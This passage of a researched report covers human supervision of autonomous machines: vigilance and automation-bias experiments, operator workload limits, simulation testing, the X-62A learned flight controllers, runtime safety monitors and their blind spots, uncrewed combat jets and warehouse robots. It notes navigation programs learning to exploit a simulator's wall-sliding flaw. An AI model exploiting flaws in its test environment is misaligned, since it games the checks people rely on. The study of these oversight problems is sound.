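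*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a warship with a small crew. A self-driving car can warn the driver before it leaves its approved area, or pull over if the driver isn't ready. On a warship, battle damage could force a handover without notice. The sailor who takes over may do that job only as a secondary duty, may not have followed events, and may first have to find out which system needs help. A system that can run alone only briefly does little to reduce the crew, but sailors get out of practice if it runs alone nearly all the time. Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid both continuous monitoring and occasional takeover where possible, which would rule out much of what this field calls supervised autonomy.

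The claim about lost practice is hard to test in a laboratory because skills fade over months. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 young adults three simultaneous tasks in a simple flight simulation. Most of them did everything by hand for ten minutes, had the computer do one task for the next ten, and then did that task by hand again. They performed about as well afterwards as before. This is mildly reassuring about short handovers, but ten minutes is too short for skills to fade.

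The same experiment gave an early sign that people supervise computers loosely. The computer's performance occasionally deviated slightly. When asked later which deviations they had noticed, participants reported half of those in steering, 40% of those in gauge monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic vigilance experiment in 1948. During the war, the air force had wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. After about half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps.

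Supervisors of an automatic system have another reason to relax, because the system also checks for faults. In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had another 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant until the end of the experiment, at either 14 or nine of the 16 faults caught in every ten-minute block. For the other half, it alternated between the two levels. After 40 minutes, the people with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the people with the constant computer were catching far fewer. It made no significant difference whether the constant computer caught 14 faults or nine,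 which suggests that, within that range, people stopped checking because the computer was predictable.

In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring. The people who had worked with the constant computer improved but didn't catch up with the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants in total. When participants had other tasks to do as well as monitoring the gauges, they missed more of the computer's failures if its reliability was constant than if it alternated, a difference that emerged after about 20 minutes. When they had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. An employer who gives a remote supervisor paperwork to fill the quiet hours may therefore be causing some of the inattention.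 But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as it took Mackworth's participants to start missing more signals, so an undistracted supervisor may still tire over a longer period.

The failure rate in the gauge experiments was also far higher than in most real operations. Even the better computer overlooked a fault every five minutes on average. A truck supervisor who has to prevent one crash every 50,000 miles would, at 65 miles an hour, have to do so about once every 770 hours, or two or three times in a working year. Later experiments tested whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions. This more realistic level of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. The 1993 result therefore probably understates the problem for supervisors of reliable machines, although a trained driver who could die in a crash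 has a stronger reason to pay attention than a volunteer at a computer.

A designer can also choose how much of a task to automate. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation helps while it works but hurts when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. Their evidence was a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A condition counted as more automated if the machine performed a later function, such as selecting an action instead of only analysing information, or performed the same function more fully. The meta-analysis calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently a result rose or fell as automation increased.

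| Result | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The harm seemed most likely to appear when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the ship's gun example, that would be the step from software that marks a radar track as suspicious to software that recommends firing. This is a reason to have a person select the action when mistakes would be serious and there is enough time. But rank correlations show only the direction of an effect, so a value of −0.34 could come from people who took one second longer to recover or from people who crashed.

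Professional operators may also behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scale control-room simulator, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, but they accept that their 18 experiments lacked real operators in complex workplaces. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore reasonably good for people doing simple laboratory tasks, but the trade-off remains disputed for control-room crews with years of training, who are closer to the people that a process plant employs.

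Supervising automation doesn't reliably reduce mental workload either. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found that the driver's mental workload moved away from a suitable level, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

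A person who approves each action has to recognise a bad proposal. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was correct.

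Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 23% of the time. Many of them evidently couldn't do the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, while guessing would have produced 2.5. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to take advice, so the 23% figure is not a rate of automation bias. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong.

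Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would change their answer to follow its suggestion 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the higher rate in the middle group to beginners' overconfidence. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make supervisors more inclined to accept its mistakes. But they compared people who already differed in background and didn't train anyone, so the experiment can't show what a course would do.

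Three years later, the researchers repeated the exercise with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the original sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the model's predicted rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

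Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the difference. This is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

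The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures may not show how often people ignored useful help. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but there seem to be too many trials for that. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 520 trials with AI advice, and the results include 516. If those include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, some cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already been right.

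Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the label gave no information about whether a particular suggestion was correct. Real test results should be more useful, but an officer who trusts advisers more when they are described as well tested would also give extra trust to a supplier that exaggerated its testing.

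Participants in both experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion, whereas an officer who approves targets from a program's list sees the suggestion first. At forty targets an hour, the officer has 90 seconds for each, more than the participants had, but a judgement formed after seeing the machine's answer is less independent. The cadets' low error rate may therefore not carry over to approving targets.

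The aircraft experiments also couldn't measure omissions, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured them in 1999 with students who monitored a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without an aid missed only about 3% of the same events. The students with the aid stopped reading the gauges for themselves, presumably because it was usually right.

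### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots use *fan-out* to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to help it. While one robot receives help, the others have to keep going on their own, so

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

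A robot that runs for 10 minutes between requests and needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 10 / 0.5 + 1 = 21. One supervisor could handle all 21 robots if each request arrived just as the last one was finished, but would then have no spare time.

Each robot in this example needs half a minute of help in every 10.5-minute cycle. Twenty robots need about 95% of the supervisor's time (20 × 0.5 / 10.5), and fourteen need about 67%. Because requests arrive in bunches, some robots have to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model in which the time between requests and the time for each repair vary at random around the same averages.

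| | 14 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supervisor's time needed if no robot waits | 67% | 95% |
| Average wait before help starts | 36 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Average number of robots running | 12.6 | 16.8 |

With 20 robots, the supervisor is busy only about 84% of the time, because a waiting robot can't make new requests. The six extra robots add only about four robots' worth of work. That may still be profitable in a warehouse, but a truck stopped in a traffic lane could be hit while it waits 83 seconds for advice.

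Fan-out also depends on what counts as interaction time. If the supervisor needs another 20 seconds to understand each scene before acting, the interaction time rises to 50 seconds and the fan-out falls from 21 to 13. A company that times only the mouse clicks will badly overestimate how many machines its staff can supervise. The formula also cannot set a safe number for robots that fail without asking for help.

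Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the limit experimentally in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, redirected them to urgent new targets and handled secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, their situational awareness and their performance on three measures fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance starts to suffer seriously when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. A person could supervise at most 14 of the robots in the example without exceeding that threshold.

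The 70% limit is more useful than the count of 16 because the count depends on the specific missiles and screen used in the experiment. An operator could handle more missiles if the only task were to confirm a destination every hour, and fewer if the task included steering. The participants' naval background makes the result more relevant to warships than a result from students would be, but the simulation couldn't reproduce the strain of a real attack or the boredom of weeks without one.

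One of the few measurements outside a laboratory comes from OFFSET, a programme on urban robot swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker report it in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). In the programme's final exercise, at an Army training site built like a town, one person commanded a swarm of drones and ground robots. The researchers estimated the commander's total workload from five components. It frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.

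If each of 100 robots needed 30 seconds of individual help, the fan-out formula would require each robot to run alone for 49.5 minutes at a time. A swarm commander avoids that by giving orders to groups. However, a group's progress on a map can look normal while one of its robots is in trouble, and a completed mission doesn't show whether the commander noticed every such robot. OFFSET therefore shows that one person can direct 100 robots through a mission, but not that one person can supervise the safety of each robot. The commander also came from one of the teams that developed the swarms, so an ordinary soldier might have found the same exercise harder.

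### Measures that keep supervisors alert

Parasuraman's participants monitored the computer more carefully when its reliability varied. A company would not sensibly make a reliable machine worse to keep its supervisors attentive, but it can return the task to them from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency and reproduces several of the experimental findings in a computer model. Short periods of manual work also address Bainbridge's concern that operators lose their skills. They are practical in a process plant, where an operator can run a pump by hand for ten minutes, but not in a truck with nobody in the driver's seat, whose remote staff would need a simulator.

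*Rotation* has been studied the longest. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance no longer declined over the two hours. A control centre can copy this fairly easily by alternating supervisors between watching and other duties. But each new supervisor needs time to learn what is happening, and if that takes five minutes, it uses up a sixth of a half-hour shift unless the two supervisors overlap.

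*Planted test events* make failures seem less rare to the supervisor. In airport security, software sometimes inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray images that staff inspect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used artificial baggage images to test whether people miss targets more often when they are rare. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The finding supports planting more events, though the participants were searching for objects without an automatic system to rely on.

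Test events also let a company measure what share of errors its supervisors miss. If supervisors catch 60 planted errors out of 60, the 3/*n* rule puts the 95% upper bound on their miss rate at 5%. This applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot and supervisors can't tell them apart. The company can show remote supervisors a recorded scene in which a truck is about to misread a barrier, whereas planting the same error in a moving truck would endanger people. Unless the company logs the tests separately, they will raise the recorded intervention rate.

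*Alerts* turn a monitoring task into a request for help, which people handle much better. The drawback is that people can come to rely on the alerts to tell them when to look, as Skitka's students did. An alert therefore adds the most protection when it comes from a sensor that doesn't share the main system's blind spots. A display that continuously shows what the machine is doing might reduce this dependence. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual components of a system. A third experiment didn't reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures. This exception matters for supervised autonomy because trucks and drones are closer to the second type.

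*Forced justification* makes people think before they approve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations alone can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs on 199 participants, including one that asked for a decision before it revealed the AI's suggestion. Participants who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received only the suggestion and an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least.

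That dislike is a practical problem when an officer has forty approvals an hour. If each written reason takes 30 seconds, the officer spends 20 minutes of the hour writing and has 60 seconds instead of 90 to examine each target. Busy officers may also start pasting the same sentence into every box. A reviewer can check for this by occasionally planting a wrong target in the list and reading the officer's reason for approving it.

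## Simulation, test ranges and supervised trials

Supervisors miss some of a machine's errors, so developers try to find as many as they can before anyone has to rely on the supervisor. They usually combine several types of test, because each type fails to reveal some problems that another can. The table uses a driverless warehouse truck as an example.

| Test | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
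| Scenario library: engineers run every software version through a fixed set of situations | An update that stops recognising a person pushing a cart | Situations that nobody put in the library |
| Simulation with randomised conditions | Rare combinations, such as a wet floor, a heavy load and a worker who steps out late | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as glare from plastic wrap |
| Silent running beside a human driver | Misread sights, such as a poster that the software takes for a worker | What would have happened if the software had been driving |
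| Closed range | Weak brakes, slow electronics, sensors that fail in dust | People who don't follow a script |
| Live operation with a safety operator | Surprises from real sites and real people | Very rare failures, and harm that the operator prevented |

Simulation is the only practical way to try many combinations of conditions. Five conditions with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations. At a minute per run, testing them all would take about ten weeks of non-stop driving on a closed range, or just over eight hours of simulation on 200 computers.

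A less obvious weakness of silent running is that it can hide how small errors add up. If the software steered the truck two centimetres too far left every second, the truck would be 60 centimetres off course after 30 seconds, perhaps against the racking. In silent running, the human driver keeps the truck in the middle of the aisle, so the log records only a long series of tiny disagreements between the software and the driver.

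### How well simulation predicts the field

A simulator can be wrong in ways that software learns to exploit. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Abhishek Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy and had nine navigation programs drive a small robot through both. They calculated how well a program's success in simulation predicted its success in the real room. With the simulator settings from a public competition, the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 would have meant perfect agreement on which programs were better.

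The main cause was that simulated robots could slide along a wall after hitting it. The programs had learned to use this as a shortcut, but a real robot gets stuck. When the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. They had tuned the simulator with real runs in one laboratory, so the figure could be lower in another building.

Even a correlation of 1 between simulated and real success rates wouldn't make the simulated rates accurate. If three programs succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but 60%, 50% and 40% of real ones, the simulator ranks them correctly but overstates each rate by 30 percentage points. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing between two versions of the software, but not for deciding whether the better one can run without a supervisor.

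Military testers face the same gap. Throughout 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with the arms company Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train software to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, engineers trained dozens of learned controllers (control programs that a computer develops through practice) in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, hoping that real flight would fall within the range of variations. The best controllers moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew a modified F-16 against simulated missiles in about six flights.

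The controllers mostly manoeuvred as expected. One surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose down to turn left, which lifted them out of their seats. The participants judged that the skills had transferred from simulation to flight, but Aerospace America reports no measurement of how closely the two matched. The project tried out algorithms for measuring this, according to The Aviationist (2026), so a figure may exist. Until the Air Force or Lockheed Martin publishes one, Have Remy is weaker evidence about simulation than the experiment with the small robot.

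### The X-62A

The aircraft in Have Remy was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. It became the main test aircraft for learned controllers through Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA began in 2019.

In August 2020, a learned controller won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The Washington Times (2024) reports that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. A controller that does not keep the minimum distance between aircraft might win a simulated gun battle by nearly ramming its opponent, which would be dangerous in a real dogfight.

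Four teams put their controllers in the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA saved a year or more by skipping a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft. The programme manager said the team met no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The controllers started with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, then flew nose to nose with the other jet. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which left little more than a second before collision if that was their closing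 speed.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during these fights. They monitored its systems and switched between controllers, but they never had to take over, according to Defense News (2024).

The X-62A also has a system of "safety trips", which engineers proved in the late 1990s and did not change when they installed the learned controllers. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Current quotes the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, who called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots" but said that every test flight had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

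The two expert pilots never took over, which is good evidence that the controllers could fly hard manoeuvres close to another aircraft without alarming them. The pilots also had a strong reason to intervene if they saw danger, because a collision would have endangered them too. But the lack of takeovers falls well short of showing that the controllers could fly safely alone.

Kohler says only that the pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. A safety trip can disconnect a controller before a pilot acts, so the controller may have issued dangerous commands even in fights without a takeover. The number of trips would be more informative than the number of takeovers.

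The sample is also small. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound at one takeover in seven flights. The software changed by an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights did not test the same system.

The conditions were fairly easy in some respects. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. A controller with reliable information about the other jet's position avoids one of the hardest parts of air combat. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force said who won, so the fights provide little evidence of how well the controllers performed.

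Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes an April 2026 test in which a controller used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. By July, a learned controller had also flown one of several ordinary F-16s that the Air Force had converted for such tests. A pilot stays aboard and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) acknowledges that "many hard questions remain" about whether such software will perform well in the confusion of war.

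### How a runtime monitor works

The safety trips are an example of a runtime monitor. The general design has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the simple controller had to take over just after that command.
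3. If the simple controller could still reach safety, the command goes through.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once there is enough margin, or when a person allows it.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller well before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 300 feet a second and the simple controller needs four seconds to level out. If the descent slows steadily, the aircraft loses 600 feet in that time. A half-second delay before the manoeuvre starts adds another 150 feet. The switch therefore has to happen at least 750 feet above the minimum altitude, although an aircraft in level flight could safely fly much lower.

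A sudden switch is safe but ends the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that takes control gradually. It predicts the path of the simple controller's manoeuvre and finds the smallest margin *h* along it. It then mixes the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{simple}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

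Here β determines how early the monitor begins to interfere. If β is 0.01 per foot, the simple controller has about 5% of the influence when the predicted margin is 300 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

The researchers tried this on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a learned controller. Over five flights and 14 tests, pilots tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position. In one test, the monitor kept the aircraft between the required 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. In the acceleration test, the measured force went over the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late.

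The mathematical guarantee does not rule out that small overshoot, because it applies to a model of the aircraft that ignored wind and treated the jet as a single point. The flights are evidence that the model was close enough under those conditions. An earlier simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), did put a similar monitor over a learned controller. The monitor worked there too, but only after the researchers had tuned it to avoid breaking other limits.

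A monitor lets developers try an unproven controller earlier because the safety argument no longer depends on that controller. They verify the monitor and the simple controller once, and retraining the unproven controller does not change either. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the X-62A team can update a controller and fly it again within hours.

But a monitor protects only against hazards that it can sense and that its designers wrote down. If the altimeter reads 800 feet too high, the monitor will let the aircraft fly 800 feet too low. If nobody wrote a rule about birds, the monitor won't steer around a flock.

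Unlisted hazards are common in aviation. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the problem. A monitor can probably take over watching the altitude, but it is probably a poor substitute for a pilot when someone has to work out what to do about a fault that nobody predicted.

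### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The X-62A always had someone aboard to deal with such faults, but the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets. They will fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Air Force wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A on 31 October.

Anduril automated the YFQ-44A from its first flight. According to Janes, an operator started the flight by pressing a button, and the aircraft flew its route and landed without anyone at a stick and throttle. The company said all its taxi tests had worked the same way. After starting the mission, the operator watched while the software carried out the manoeuvres.

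TWZ's *Anduril's YFQ-44 Fury 'Fighter' Drone Has Flown (Updated)* reports that Anduril tested autonomy first because it considered it the hardest part. Every flight therefore produces evidence about the software, but engineers have to find faults in a new airframe and new software at the same time, with no pilot aboard to save the aircraft.

A General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was a new design for this prototype.

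A runtime monitor might not have prevented this crash. If the simple controller had used the same wrong weight, its recovery manoeuvre could have failed as well. A monitor that estimated the weight separately, for example from how quickly the jet accelerated on the runway, would have had a better chance.

The Air Force added weapons in stages in 2026. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so engineers could check its handling. They then tested the data link in a simulated environment to make sure the aircraft carried out the operator's commands exactly. In July the YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". So the aircraft needs approval to fire, but not to make each turn. The YFQ-42A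 fired its first missile in November, from an internal bay, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

A shot at a digital target can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the release command works, but not whether the aircraft's sensors would find a real enemy or whether the missile would hit one. Australia went further in a December 2025 test of Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28, described in Airforce Technology's *Boeing and RAAF MQ-28 air-to-air autonomous weapon engagement*. A crewed fighter identified a target drone and shared its position, an operator on another aircraft authorised the shot, and the MQ-28 destroyed the drone. This tested the whole chain from identifying the target to hitting it, though everyone involved expected the drone to be there.

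The American programme's schedule also limited how much the tests could influence purchases. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June 2026, a month before the YFQ-44A fired its first missile (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The Air Force can still correct faults in later aircraft, but cancelling is harder once production has begun.

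In October a pilot controlled the YFQ-44A less directly. Flying an F-22, the pilot gave the drone broad tactical commands, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks the drone performed. It would be just as important to know how often the pilot had to correct the drone, since someone flying a fighter has little attention to spare for supervising another aircraft.

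### Test policy for systems that learn

Defence testers traditionally check a finished weapon against a list of things it must do. This doesn't suit a learned controller well, because nobody can list all its possible behaviours and each round of training may change them. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) propose adding a list of things the machine must never do.

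They call these "negative requirements". An uncrewed submarine might have to stay out of certain waters, keep its distance from undersea cables and abort its mission if its sensors deteriorate. A separate program, which they call a "sidecar", enforces the list by blocking forbidden actions. A different contractor could build the sidecar, so that the company rewarded for mission performance isn't also responsible for the limits. Testers check the main software against the same list after every update.

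This is a sensible use of the runtime monitor, and the separate contractor addresses a conflict of interest. But the sidecar has the same weakness as other monitors. Suppose a submarine's estimate of its position drifts by 0.5% of the distance it travels. After 400 kilometres the estimate may be two kilometres off, and a sidecar that uses it could let the submarine enter forbidden waters. A rule such as "do not fire at civilians" is harder to enforce than "do not fire outside this area" because the sidecar must recognise civilians rather than just know a position, and that may be as difficult for it as for the controller it supervises.

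Repeating the tests after each update also takes a lot of work. Testing 50 negative requirements with 300 different trials each takes 15,000 trials. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for each requirement is 1%. Computers could run those trials in about a day, but one vessel would need 20 months at sea to run them at an hour each. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation.

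The thesis is not official policy, and Fasano and Silva applied their framework only to an imaginary programme. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, which gives instructions for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In an operational test, ordinary service members use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. This matters for learned controllers because trials with expert test pilots and cooperative opponents can miss weaknesses that a tired crew and a real enemy would expose.

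The armed services run these tests, but the Pentagon's operational test office approves the test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work.

The cut doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tests, and some of the office's work may well have duplicated the work of the services' own testers. But the services want the weapons they test, so someone without that interest should ask what a test plan leaves out. Such a reviewer might notice, for instance, that no test of a runtime monitor includes a faulty sensor.

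Learning systems add to this work because they change often. If a weapon's software changes every month and one reviewer needs two weeks to review each update independently, that weapon takes 24 weeks of the reviewer's time a year. Twenty such weapons would need about ten full-time reviewers, more than a fifth of the office's remaining staff. The office could review only the largest updates, but then it would have to rely on the service or the manufacturer to say which ones are large.

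## The record of robots in warehouses and factories

Warehouse companies can do much of their testing during normal operations, because most robot errors there only cause a delay of a few seconds or a dropped item. This gives them far larger samples than an air force gets from test flights. But they mostly publish data on speed and damaged goods. Few companies disclose how often a person has to help a robot, and injuries to people working beside the robots appear in separate statistics.

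### From the fence to the shared floor

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made the low, wheeled robots now known as drive units. A drive unit slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker at the edge of the storage area. It navigates by reading codes on the floor. A fence keeps people out of this area, so the robots have little need to recognise them.

A fence protects people well, but nearby robots have to stop whenever somebody enters the storage area, for example to pick up a bottle that has fallen off a shelf. Amazon later gave the workers who go in a vest that signals their presence to the robots, which then slow down or take another route. This shortens the interruption, but the vest protects only the people who wear it.

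Amazon's Proteus robot, announced in 2022, moves carts of packages through unfenced areas where employees walk. It slows down or stops when its sensors detect someone in its way. Safety standards require the same kind of protection on driverless pallet trucks. Amazon doesn't appear to have published Proteus's speed limits, detection distances or collision record, so outsiders can't compare its safety with that of a fenced area.

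The fence and the sensors, like the pallet truck's scanner, work without a supervisor, so cost can be the main factor when a warehouse decides how much help to give its robots.

### Asking for help below a threshold

Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, sells software for robotic picking arms and a system that lets workers it calls crew chiefs help the arms remotely. According to Robotics 24/7, the arm alerts a crew chief when the software's confidence in a pick falls below a threshold. New and partly hidden items are among the things that confuse the software, the company's co-founder says in Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy*. Some requests are very simple, as when a worker in the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief* sees an empty blue tote on the screen and clicks "Empty", and the robot moves on.

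A higher threshold prevents more errors but produces more requests for help. Suppose that in 1,000 picks, an arm has a 99% chance of success on 900 easy ones, 90% on 80 harder ones and 50% on the last 20. The table assumes that the arm's estimates are accurate, that it makes 600 picks an hour, that a remote worker answers each request in ten seconds, and that the answer always works. It also assumes that each worker is busy 70% of the time, the limit that Cummings and Guerlain proposed.

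| The arm asks for help below | Requests per 1,000 picks | Failures per 1,000 picks | Arms per remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27 | No worker needed |
| 60% confidence | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| 95% confidence | 100 | 9 | 4 |

With the threshold at 60%, every two requests prevent one failure. Raising it to 95% requires about five times as many remote workers, and preventing each additional failure takes ten additional requests.

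The best threshold depends on what a failure costs. If the chance of success is *p*, asking for help pays when

$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of a failure} > \text{cost of an answer}$$

Suppose a remote worker's answer to a robot arm's request for help costs 10 cents in wages and lost output. If a failure breaks a $10 item, the arm should request help whenever its confidence is below 99%. If a failure only requires another try, which costs 5 cents, it should never request help. Cheaper remote labour justifies more requests, so a company that cuts the cost of each answer may reasonably have a higher intervention rate.

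Plus One's crew chief says that one person can control 20 or more robots at once. Port San Antonio (2020), the business campus where the company is based, put the number at "dozens". Both are promotional claims, and neither includes a request rate or waiting time. Under the assumptions in the table, 21 arms per person is feasible only if each arm needs help with no more than about one pick in 50. Plus One has celebrated a billion picks, but readers can't tell from that total how many needed a crew chief.

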